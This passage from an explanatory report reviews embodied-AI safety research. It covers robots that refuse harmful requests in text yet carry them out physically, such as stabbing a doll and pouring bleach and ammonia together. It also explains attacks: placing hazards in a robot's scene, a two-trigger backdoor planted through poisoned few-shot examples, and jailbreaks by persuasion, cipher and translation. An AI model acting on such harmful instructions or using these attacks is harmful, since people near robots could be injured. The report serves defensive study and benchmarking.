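|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| Written plan, told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Program for the robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, using camera images | 19% |
| Joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

The second row matters most because it shows that knowing about the robot isn't enough to make models comply. Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals either. Given a list of the objects, models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples when writing a plan, but never when moving the gripper. On a real two-armed robot, models refused in 18% of 612 trials with gripper control and 41% of 252 trials with joint control. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

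These results support BadRobot's claim that models that refuse a harmful request in words do not reliably refuse to act on it. The cause varies, however. Some models mistook the doll for a bag. Claude Fable 5.1 usually read the labels on bottles of bleach and ammonia and still tried to pour them together. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. Only the last case looks like a pure failure of safety training, and stabbing a doll is not in itself violent. The test used five tasks with one wording for each, so a different choice of tasks could easily change the overall percentages.

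### Models that output movements directly

All the robots so far depend on a language model that writes a plan, a program or a set of positions. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements itself. According to Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, most such models learn by imitating demonstrations. Training lowers

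$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},l)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the movement the demonstrator made at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far, $l$ is the instruction, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that movement. The loss falls as the model gets better at copying. Unless some demonstrations show a robot declining a task, nothing in the formula teaches it to decline.

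Of the three weaknesses BadRobot describes, only the failure to recognise harm applies fully to these models. Safety misalignment has no direct counterpart, because the models give no spoken reply that their actions could contradict. Contextual jailbreaks are mostly unnecessary, because the models hardly ever refuse.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave two of these models ordinary kitchen tasks with a reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. In simulation, π0.5 completed 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and 95.4 to 96.6% with a harmful one, even when the instruction stated the harm outright. The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed every task with either kind of reason because it could not handle the extra sentence, so its failures on the harmful ones are not evidence of caution.

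Karne and Balaji also tested three text filters that could screen instructions before the robot moves. The filters caught 92 to 98% of explicitly harmful instructions but at most 6% of those that only implied the harm, whereas human readers recognised 82% of the implied ones. This fits the simpler explanation of conceptual deception, which is that safety checks respond more to alarming words than to consequences.

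Harm can also depend on the objects involved. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need the same movements, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained four vision-language-action models only on the safe tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out the dangerous ones more often. Improving a robot's skill can therefore make it more dangerous, and a clumsy robot can look safer than it is.

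An attacker may be able to make a robot do harm without giving it a harmful instruction. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the instruction unchanged and placed a hazardous or fragile object where the robot was likely to hit or grab it. A filter that checks only the instruction cannot catch this attack. In simulation, average attack success rates on six models ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA, the weakest at ordinary tasks, to 95.5% for π0.5.

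These models can at least learn to refuse dangerous tasks. When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of a robot backing away from such tasks, the rate at which a real arm carried them out fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. The training worked less well when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike, because the models had partly learned surface cues. Freezing is also not always safe for a robot that has already picked something up. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) argues that the model must also learn an alternative action suited to the robot's current state.

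## How else can embodied agents fail, and what does Liu propose?

In the RedVLA tests, robots did damage without receiving a harmful instruction, because someone had changed the room around them. Liu has studied indirect attacks like this since 2020, first by altering the objects around a simulated agent and later by tampering with the examples that a language model imitates when it programs a robot. Liu also co-wrote two 2025 papers, one presenting AGENTSAFE, a benchmark, and the other presenting RoboSafe, a separate guardrail that can block or change an action before the robot carries it out.

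### Altered objects in a simulated house

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, which Liu and seven co-authors published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020, targeted agents that answer questions about a simulated house. An agent starts somewhere in the house and receives a question, such as what colour the car is. It has to find the car before it can answer.

A sticker at a check-out only has to fool a network that processes one picture, but a moving agent relies on a series of views, so an object that misleads it in one view may have little effect. The team therefore estimated how much each recent view contributed to the agent's decision and picked out the objects in the most influential views. They then changed the textures and 3D shapes of those objects to increase the agent's error. An attacker could mislead the agent this way with objects not mentioned in the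 question.

The team used EQA-v1, a public set of such questions, and reported that the attack worked with both white-box and black-box access. But the experiments were simulated, and a real attacker would have to get specially made objects into someone's home. The agents could also do little harm, since they only walked and answered questions.

### Poisoned examples for a robot's programmer

Developers often get a language model to program a robot by showing it a few examples, each pairing a task with a program. The model imitates the examples without changing its weights. In *Compromising LLM Driven Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2025), Liu, the first author, and eleven co-authors used this practice to plant a backdoor.

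The attacker has only black-box access to the model, but must get a few poisoned examples into the developer's prompt. The backdoor then needs two triggers, and the robot works normally unless both are present. Certain words in a request make the model write a program with a hidden defect, and something the robot sees makes the defect run.

To make the poisoned examples convincing, the team had one language model revise them repeatedly in response to criticism from another. They designed five kinds of defect, which might make a robot leak private information (an attack on confidentiality), do its task wrongly (integrity) or stop working (availability). The attack worked in tests of robot planning, object handling and visual reasoning, and the team also demonstrated it on a real driving system.

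This attack puts its poison in readable text, unlike BadCLIP, which hides a backdoor in a model's weights. Deleting the bad examples removes the poison. A developer could also spot a strange condition in the finished program, but only by reading the code before running it.

### A benchmark of harmful household orders

In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested what vision-language models do when a user orders a household robot to cause harm. Liu and Zonghao Ying are joint first authors of the June 2025 version. Liu presented the work in July at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

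The team took 45 scenes from AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors. For each scene, they prepared ten ordinary instructions and thirty hazardous ones, the latter split evenly among harm to people, damage to the surroundings and damage to the robot itself. That makes 450 ordinary tasks and 1,350 hazardous ones. They then applied six jailbreak methods, including persuasion, ciphers, nested stories and translation into other languages, to the hazardous tasks to produce 8,100 further instructions.

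The benchmark defines the set $T$ of unsafe instructions as

$$T=\{I\mid \exists a\in\Pi(I):\ \mathrm{harm}(a,x)>\tau_x\}$$

where $\Pi(I)$ is the plan that follows from instruction $I$, $a$ is one action in it, and $x$ is a person, an object or the robot. The instruction is unsafe if even one action would do more damage to $x$ than the threshold $\tau_x$ allows.

A model sees the scene and writes a plan, and an adapter translates each step into a command for the simulator. Liu and colleagues scored these stages separately. The perception score measures how many relevant objects the model identified. For planning, GPT-4 judged whether the model refused and whether it produced a complete plan, and some answers did neither. The action score is the share of instructions the simulator carried out.

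No model refused an ordinary task. Refusal rates for orders to harm people ranged from 32% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 90% for GLM-4V-9B, a small open model. The rates ranged from 2% to 28% for orders to damage the surroundings, such as setting fire to the curtains, and from 4% to 33% for orders to damage the robot.

The team says that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics inspired the three categories, but the match is loose. Under Asimov's Second Law, a robot must obey people unless that would harm someone, and under his Third Law it may protect itself only if that doesn't conflict with the first two laws. A robot that followed the laws strictly would put its hand in the oven if its owner told it to. *AGENTSAFE* counts this as a failure, which is a sensible standard for a product.

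Low action scores are also weak evidence of safety. GLM carried out no orders to harm people, but it also carried out only 4.67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64 to 70% for the other four models. The simulator doesn't support every action, so a harmful plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's caution. The results list GPT-4o as carrying out 11.33% of orders to harm people, but the accompanying text has Grok as the worst model, at 4.44%, so one figure may be wrong.

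### Did jailbreaks lower refusals?

Liu and colleagues write that jailbreaks "significantly reduced" the refusal rate, but their results support this for only one of the five models. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, with the rates under jailbreak averaged over the six methods.

| Model | Harm people, plain | Harm people, jailbroken | Damage surroundings, plain | Damage surroundings, jailbroken |
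|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90.00 | 58.33 | 27.56 | 16.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.44 | 61.73 | 3.56 | 24.73 |
| GPT-4o | 84.67 | 84.94 | 11.56 | 48.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.22 | 55.41 | 2.44 | 14.77 |
| Grok 2 | 60.22 | 64.89 | 4.22 | 11.40 |

For orders to damage the robot, refusals likewise fell for GLM and rose for the other four models.

Jailbreaks also made all five models produce fewer complete plans. On average, the models produced complete plans for 30% of jailbroken orders to damage the surroundings, down from 76% without a jailbreak, and for 10% of jailbroken orders to harm people, down from 35%. GLM neither refused nor produced a complete plan for about 73% of jailbroken orders to damage the surroundings. Disguising an order in a cipher or a long story seems to have confused the models more than it persuaded them. Chatbot jailbreaks did poorly in BadRobot's tests too.

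There were small exceptions. Grok carried out slightly more of the jailbroken orders to damage the surroundings than of the plain ones (14.91% against 12.22%), and Gemini's rate for orders to harm people rose from 0.22% to 3.07% with jailbreaking. The plain and jailbroken figures may come from different sets of tasks. Most of the detailed jailbreak percentages are multiples of 1/114, while each plain category had 450 instructions, so the team probably tested the jailbreaks on only about a quarter of the tasks.

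### The later version

The paper changed considerably before it appeared at CVPR in 2026. In *AGENTSAFE*, the October 2025 revision, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and two agent designs that organise planning differently. Liu is ninth of the ten authors. They conclude that models fail to turn "hazard recognition into safe planning and execution". The perception scores can't show that the models recognise hazards, because they measure whether a model identifies the objects, and a model can identify a lighter and a curtain without recognising a fire risk.

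The supplement to *AGENTSAFE* (2026) gives jailbreak results for eight of the newer models, and the results vary widely. When the team used persuasion to disguise orders to harm people, Claude Opus 4 refused 98.25% of them and carried out none, while Step-v1-8k, a Chinese model, refused 6.14% and carried out 28.95%. But a low refusal rate did not always mean danger. Claude Opus 4 refused none of the orders written in cipher, but it didn't produce a complete plan for any of them.

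GPT-5-mini's results for translated orders look like an error and need checking. Its refusal rate is exactly 0% and its completion rate exactly 90% in all three categories of harm, whereas its results for the other methods vary by category.

The supplement has no results for plain orders, but Papernotes' *AGENTSAFE* page, a third-party summary, gives some from the main paper. It reports that GPT-5-mini carried out 70.60% of plain orders to harm people. With jailbreaks other than translation, the supplement's figure is never above 20%. According to the summary, the published paper now concludes that jailbreaks often backfire on embodied agents, which is nearly the opposite of the June 2025 claim.

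*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an outside review, groups *AGENTSAFE* with other benchmarks for embodied agents. It finds that these benchmarks do somewhat better than others at measuring safety and usefulness together, but describes them as narrow in method and concentrated in household simulators, with few tests in open or realistic settings.

### RoboSafe

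A refusal test works best when the order itself reveals the danger, but sometimes the danger depends on the scene. "Turn on the microwave" is harmless if there is soup inside and dangerous if there is a fork. *RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025), on which Liu is ninth of ten authors, presents a guardrail for such cases. The guardrail uses a second vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and needs only black-box access to the agent. It receives the instruction, the current scene and the action the agent is about to take.

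Suppose the agent is about to switch on the microwave with the fork inside. The guardrail's first check is whether the action is dangerous in the current scene. It lists the visible objects with their states and materials, looks up three similar cases in its memory, and writes a short piece of code that tests for the danger. If the test finds metal in the microwave, the guardrail blocks the action.

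The other check detects steps the agent has skipped or forgotten. Before the task begins, the guardrail derives rules about the order of steps from the instruction, such as taking the fork out before switching the microwave on. It compares these rules with the agent's recent actions and inserts any missing step, after which the agent can return to its plan. The same method can make an agent turn off a stove within a set number of steps.

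In simplified notation, the guardrail intervenes when

$$L^f(a_t\mid o_t,M)\ \lor\ L^b(a_t\mid \Psi,H)=1$$

where $a_t$ is the proposed action, $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, $M$ is the set of remembered cases, $\Psi$ is the set of rules about order, and $H$ is the record of recent actions. $L^f$ is 1 if the action is dangerous in the scene, and $L^b$ is 1 if it breaks a rule about order. Either is enough.

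The main tests used *SafeAgentBench*, another set of household tasks in AI2-THOR. Li and colleagues report that the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of its openly hazardous tasks. The *RoboSafe* team tested their guardrail and four rivals on three agent designs, all running on GPT-4o. These are the averages in per cent.

| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
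|---|---|---|
| None | 84.11 | 96.22 |
| RoboSafe | 4.78 | 89.00 |
| ThinkSafe | 7.56 | 24.11 |
| GuardAgent | 54.22 | 53.89 |
| AgentSpec | 66.22 | 91.22 |
| Poex | 74.92 | 39.11 |

The paper's headline result is a 36.8% cut in risky actions compared with "leading baselines". That number matches the relative drop from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, which is less than three percentage points. The ordinary-task results in the last column are stronger. ThinkSafe blocks so much that the agents complete only about a quarter of these tasks, whereas RoboSafe lowers their completion rate by 7.22 points.

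RoboSafe did less well on long tasks where the danger lies in the order of the steps. It raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.67%, but nearly two in three plans were still unsafe or incomplete. None of the competing methods helped much.

The comparison also somewhat favours RoboSafe. The team generated its first safety knowledge from eight examples in the training part of *SafeAgentBench*, then tested RoboSafe on the separate test part. This is a legitimate split, but both parts use the same simulator and collection of household hazards. GuardAgent also received eight examples from the benchmark, but ThinkSafe, AgentSpec and Poex rely on a model's judgement or on fixed rules and prompts, so a test in a different environment would be fairer to them.

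RoboSafe adds new cases to its memory as it works. It saves a case only if the code for the case's safety test runs without error, but that code can still express a bad rule. The paper doesn't test what happens if such mistakes build up over months of use.

When the team used BadRobot's contextual jailbreak on the agents, RoboSafe let through only 5.22% of dangerous tasks. They credit its reliance on the observed scene and past actions, which the jailbreak doesn't change. However, the attack targeted the agent, not the guardrail. The guardrail also takes the user's instruction and camera images as input, and earlier work by Liu and others shows that both can mislead a vision-language model. An attacker who knew about RoboSafe could try to fool the agent and the guardrail at once.

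The guardrail reportedly increases the time per action only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. But 0.02 seconds is very little time for a call to a large vision-language model, so the measurement may leave out some of the guardrail's reasoning.

The physical test was a demonstration on a small myCobot arm with two dangerous tasks, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden block onto a figure lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times, but only after the arm had picked up the object, and in the first task it was still holding the knife when it stopped. The team reports no repeated trials, success rates, or ordinary tasks for the arm.

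Papernotes describes another defence in the CVPR version of *AGENTSAFE*, called SAFE-AUDIT, which acts before the agent makes a plan. GPT-4o reads the agent's first thoughts about a task and rewrites them as a refusal if they would lead to harm. The summary reports that SAFE-AUDIT cut the average completion rate for orders to damage the surroundings to 0.48% and slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks.

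### What Liu says alone and with others

Liu's stated goals, according to Liu's personal homepage, are to narrow the gap between how machines and people learn and to build systems that are "both intelligent and trustworthy". The research interests listed are technical, including attacks, robustness, interpretability, and fairness testing. Liu takes no position there on regulation or long-term risks from AI.

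The joint papers make more specific proposals, which Liu shares with the co-authors. In the June 2025 version of *AGENTSAFE*, Liu and colleagues want to extend the tests to physical robots and systems of several agents. They call for adversarial training and "prompt hardening", which means making an agent's standing instructions harder to override. They also promise to release the data and code under a research-only licence that forbids use in safety-critical systems without safeguards.

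*RoboSafe* argues for guardrails on practical grounds, since a company that deploys a robot often can't retrain the model inside it but can check each action. The paper proposes testing the guardrail on more kinds of robot, on longer and more complex tasks, and against unforeseen attacks.

The most direct proposals on law and policy are in an appendix to BadRobot, which calls for robot safety standards, risk-based regulation, and human oversight. Risk-based regulation would put stricter duties on a robot that handles knives near people than on one that sorts parcels behind a fence. Physical safety standards, such as limits on speed and force, work even when the language model complies with a harmful request. But they can't stop a robot from gently placing a harmful substance within a child's reach, so checks on plans and human supervision would have to address that risk. Liu probably had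 only a supporting role in BadRobot, so the appendix is weak evidence of Liu's own views on policy.
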